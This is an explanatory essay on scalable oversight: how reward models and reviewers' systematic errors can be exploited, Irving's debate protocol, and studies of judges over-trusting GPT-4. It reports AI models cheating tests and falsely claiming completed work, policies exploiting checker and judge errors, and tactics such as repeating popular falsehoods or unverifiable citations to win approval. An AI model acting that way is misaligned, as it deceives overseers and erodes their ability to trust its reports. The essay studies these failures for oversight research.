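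Training with a reward model may also plateau less often than training with a checker that only accepts or rejects answers. In the arithmetic experiments, learning stalled because every answer had earned full marks. A reward model can keep giving higher scores to more polished answers, so the policy may keep moving in the wrong direction.

Developers can collect new human judgements of the trained policy's answers and use them to update the reward model. This would correct the reward model where it differed from what people prefer, but it would not correct people's own mistakes. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish annotators' feedback from that of ordinary users. They accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how much training on annotators' feedback does the same.

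## The argument for assuming the worst

If training can seek out an overseer's mistakes, a developer may want to plan for mistakes in the worst possible places. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseers make systematic errors.
2. A capable learner will concentrate on those errors.
3. Nobody knows where all of them are.
4. A safe method must therefore work wherever the errors fall.

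In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The model that best predicts their ratings therefore includes those errors and gives high scores to the cases that fool people. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximized those scores would kill its overseers.

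The earlier algebra supports the claim about learning, since the best-fitting reward absorbs any consistent bias. Yudkowsky also argues that nothing outside the ratings will correct the mistake. A false belief about the world leads to failed predictions, which training can use to correct the belief, but an objective that matches the ratings on every tested case and is wrong elsewhere causes no such failures. His conclusion is about a perfect learner and a perfect maximizer, so it doesn't tell us how much harm a weaker system would do.

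### Can networks ignore bad labels?

Zack Davis (2024) raised an objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the pessimistic Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir argues that because raters make mistakes, training favors a system that models how it gets rewarded over one that adopts the goals its developers intended. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible, but points out that neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make an AI system perform slightly worse.

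Her evidence comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They gave each image of a digit its correct label once, then added copies with labels drawn at random. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still identified 91% of new digits. More noise did mean that the network needed more correct labels to reach 90% accuracy. It needed 2,000 when each came with 10 random labels, and 10,000 when each came with 50.

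The network could learn because some random labels are right by chance. With ten digits and 20 random labels per correct one, the right label makes up 3 of every 21 labels, while each wrong label makes up 2. Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the noise toward particular wrong digits. This made little difference until one wrong label became almost as common as the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, according to one reader's estimate from their graph.

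*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. With K possible labels and enough data, suitable networks become as accurate as possible if the error rate is below (K − 1)/K. At an error rate of p, the right label has a share of 1 − p and each wrong label has a share of p/(K − 1), so the right label is the most common exactly when p is below that threshold. The threshold is 90% for ten digits, but only 50% for a choice between two answers.

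| Task and labels | Share of right labels | Share of each wrong label | Label learned with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, 20 random labels per correct one | 14.3% | 9.5% | Right |
| Two answers, 20 random labels per correct one | 52.4% | 47.6% | Right |
| Two answers, polished pair from the earlier example | 26.9% | 73.1% | Wrong |

Davis and Yudkowsky therefore discuss different kinds of error. Rolnick and colleagues let the errors depend on the correct digit but not on the individual image, and assumed a random process instead of an adversary. Yudkowsky means errors that depend on the content of an answer and can outnumber correct judgements on some recognizable kind of answer. A network that always learns the most common label would learn those errors too.

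A policy also generates the answers it is scored on, whereas a digit classifier has no influence over which images it receives. Suppose an overseer overrates polish by half a unit. The overseer still prefers a right answer that is 1 unit better than a polished wrong one 62.2% of the time, so the reward model ranks the pair correctly. But the policy may find a polished answer that is only 0.4 units worse than the best plain one, which the reward model will rank higher.

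This example also shows that Simplicia's objection is partly right. The policy can lose at most half a unit, because any polished answer more than half a unit worse than the best plain one would score lower than it. A bias that never exceeds a small, known size can therefore cause only a small loss. A catastrophe would happen only if overseers greatly overrated something terrible, perhaps because the system had deceived or manipulated them.

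Readers of the dialogue disagreed about what the digit experiments imply. One argued that the results fit Yudkowsky's account, since the network learned whichever label was most common. Another replied that labeling many 1s as 7s is also an error with a short description, yet it did little harm as long as most 1s were labeled correctly.

Readers also disagreed about an OpenAI experiment in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. One reader estimated that the strong model got about 34% of the language questions wrong, and that on 28% of all the questions it made the same mistake as the weak model. Others objected that the strong model might have made some of those mistakes even if it had been trained on correct labels, and that models trained with more computing power repeated fewer of the weak model's errors. But one of them also noted that the strong model often copied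 errors that were easy to predict.

### Mistakes that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) give a version of the argument that doesn't require a perfect maximizer. They discuss using AI agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of this research involves questions that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, a reviewer may have to decide how much an experiment on one model shows about whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals.

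Training for approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This happens even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, of which 50 contain an obvious mistake and 50 a subtle one. Reviewers approve all the correct results and catch 90% of the obvious mistakes but only 20% of the subtle ones, so they let through 5 obvious mistakes and 40 subtle ones. If training makes the agent's next results resemble the approved ones, the share with mistakes falls from 10% to 4.8%. But 89% of the remaining mistakes are subtle, so reviewers will catch only 28% of them, compared with 55% before.

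Bowkis and colleagues expect other features of research by AI agents to make errors harder to spot. An agent may make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat one another's errors. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

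This is mainly an argument about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. These figures show that agents sometimes produce work that only looks successful, but they don't measure how many mistakes reviewers miss.

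### Known errors and weak optimization

Yudkowsky says human errors are regular and easy to describe, which is in tension with the premise that nobody knows where they are. If he is right, people may be able to describe the errors and correct for them. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes studying whether errors can be corrected by giving more weight to confident judgements, pooling several raters' answers, letting raters discuss their answers, or giving them more time. Some of these methods could fail against a bias that all the raters share.

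Correcting the known biases would reduce the problem, but a capable policy might then start exploiting errors nobody has described, as happened when researchers retrained an AI judge on the mistakes a policy had exploited.

The premise about capable learners depends on how hard the system optimizes. In the comments on his dialogue, Davis argued that a language model starts out imitating human text and that a drift penalty keeps it from moving far from that starting point. He noted that GPT-4 could describe bribing or threatening its raters, but training had not led it to do so.

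The earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty shows that this protection depends on a strong penalty. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 2 units above every other answer. When τ, the weight of the penalty, is 1, the trained policy produces that answer about 7 times in a million. When τ is 0.2, it does so about 2% of the time, and when τ is 0.1, 99.8% of the time.

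A reader who took Doomimir's side replied that threats and bribes are poor ways to win approval, since raters know the system can't carry them out. Repeating a popular falsehood works better, as does adding detailed citations that nobody has time to check. Such answers are common in human writing, so a penalty for unusual text does little to prevent them. Raters who believe the same falsehoods won't catch them either. In the checker experiments, policies likewise mostly exploited errors that they could already trigger fairly often and that reliably earned a reward.

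Not knowing where the errors are justifies assuming the worst only if training also leads the system toward them. Suppose overseers are wrong about 1% of questions. If the system's behavior is unrelated to where those errors lie, they affect about 1% of its work, and a developer could plan for the average case. The worst case becomes relevant when training steers the system toward the errors, because it may then find them wherever they are.

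The conclusion is too strict if taken literally. With no limit on the errors, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no method can work wherever they occur. Even with a limit, caution makes a method less useful. For example, trimming discards honest comparisons along with corrupted ones.

### A limit on errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a middle position for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a person to settle directly. The answer depends on smaller claims, which depend on still smaller ones. Having people judge every claim at the bottom of this tree would take too long, so the debaters choose which branch to dispute at each level, and a person judges only the claim they end up with.

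Systematic error can defeat this method, because a debater defending a falsehood can steer the argument toward a question that people get wrong. Irving assumes that people answer a question drawn at random from a distribution μ wrongly with probability at most ε, and that nobody knows which questions they get wrong. If developers knew, they would handle those errors by other means.

One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving gives Bob an extra power. Bob chooses a rule R that marks certain questions, with R(x) = 1 for a marked question and 0 for any other. Whenever the debate consults a person on a marked question, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. The rule must satisfy

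Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε

for questions drawn from μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every set of replacements that Bob could make.

This protects against human error because the set of questions people get wrong is one of the sets Bob may mark. If a false claim succeeds only because of those errors, Bob can mark those questions and replace the wrong answers with right ones. He doesn't need to know in advance what kinds of mistakes people tend to make, provided he can find the relevant ones during training.

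The drawback is that Bob can overrule correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose ε is 1%, and a true claim's only line of support relies on a kind of question that makes up 0.5% of μ. Bob can mark all those questions and defeat the claim. He could still defeat it if it had a second independent line of the same size, but a third would exceed his limit and Alice would win. Under the assumption, Alice winning is therefore strong evidence for her claim, but Bob may win only because her claim had too little independent support.

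Bob's rule would be far too large to write out, because it must cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters learn the main question. Whenever the debate depends on whether Bob has marked a question, the protocol queries Cliff and then resets him, so that earlier questions can't influence his answer. The developer checks Cliff's limit by asking him about random questions from μ and counting how many he marks, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

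Cliff would have to plan for much of the debate in advance, which may be very hard. Building the rule as the debate proceeds might help, but different branches can raise the same question, and Irving doesn't know how to divide Bob's limit among them. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power, since they could then use only rules they can describe efficiently.

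### Which questions count, and how to measure ε

The size of ε means little until someone specifies μ, the distribution of questions. μ could be the distribution people normally receive or the one trained debaters bring to human judges, and these can differ greatly. If people are wrong about a kind of question that makes up 1% of normal questions, but debaters steer 60% of their disputes to it, judges will be wrong in at least 60% of disputes.

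A developer can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but may not know the distribution of normal questions. Irving notes that the limit on human error remains an assumption with either choice.

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's judgements. He also doubted that many useful claims would survive Bob's objections. His analogy replaces the human judge with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice claims that a particular program stops, but can't prove it without the oracle. The programs relevant to her claim are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overrule the oracle on every one of them.

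Dai asked whether Bob would choose his rule after seeing the main question, as the analogy requires, and in the version with Cliff, he does. Measuring Bob's limit over a narrower set of questions would leave him less room to overrule relevant answers. But it would also require assuming that people are rarely wrong within that set, which may be harder to defend.

One of the two ways Irving offered to set ε is to get more accurate answers, when possible, from larger teams with more expertise and time, then count how often ordinary judges disagree with them. This method also requires knowing μ, which he says is hard, and it can miss errors that both groups share. If ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions and the experts make the same mistake on 2%, the comparison will reveal only the other 3%.

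Irving also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. He admits that this isn't ideal, but expects developers to have to set many safety parameters this way. The method finds roughly the largest ε that still allows useful work, but that value may be too low. If useful work becomes impossible when ε is above 1% and people are wrong on 3% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

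In another comment, Roger Dearnaley argued that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or facing a hard task. These mistakes may be mostly random, while manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. He suggested that AI systems could study these patterns and help correct for them, but this would require systems that already aim to understand human values accurately.

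Bowkis and colleagues identify another difficulty with existing debate methods. The claims supporting a safety assessment are often probabilistic and share sources of error. Suppose ten studies test a model for a dangerous trait, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all miss the trait when it is, the chance rises to about 5%. Letting Bob overrule the judgement about that assumption could expose the weakness, but debate would still need a way to combine the probabilities correctly.

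### Judges who trust the system they are judging

Experiments suggest that human judges' errors can follow those of the system they oversee. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

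Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer from GPT-4. For GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, experts judged only 39% of the suggested research questions likely to lead a nonexpert toward the truth.

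Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. In written comments, many participants treated the lack of contradictory evidence as a reason to trust the answer.

Some increase in confidence can be reasonable. Suppose a person is 75% confident in an answer, and research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Their confidence should rise to 82% if they find no contradiction and fall to 43% if they find one. Averaged over wrong answers, it should fall to 66%. An average increase on wrong answers therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to supporting evidence, which is what Recchia and colleagues mean by confirmation bias. But there were only 12 wrong answers, so it's also possible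 that the online sources on those questions were unusually misleading.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering similar questions. Half of them only chatted and scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

These results contrast with an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model.

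That strategy can raise accuracy without catching mistakes. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 60% of the rest, the pair will score 72%, but the person will have let through every mistake on the questions they couldn't answer. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the person no longer improves the score.

One correction that AISI proposes to study, giving more weight to confident judgements, could fail in such cases because research can make judges more confident in wrong answers. The experiments also show why ε is hard to choose. A judge who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would be wrong on 25% of all questions, but on every question that GPT-4 got wrong. For Irving's assumption to hold with judges like these, ε would have to be at least 25%, which would let Bob overrule a quarter of all human answers.

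Debate is meant to give judges smaller and easier questions than the ones in these experiments. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far alignment research can be divided up this way. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds, and they caution that expert judges might do better. Earlier experiments found that debate helped judges more than advice from a single model assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did by simply reading a leading model's own best answer.
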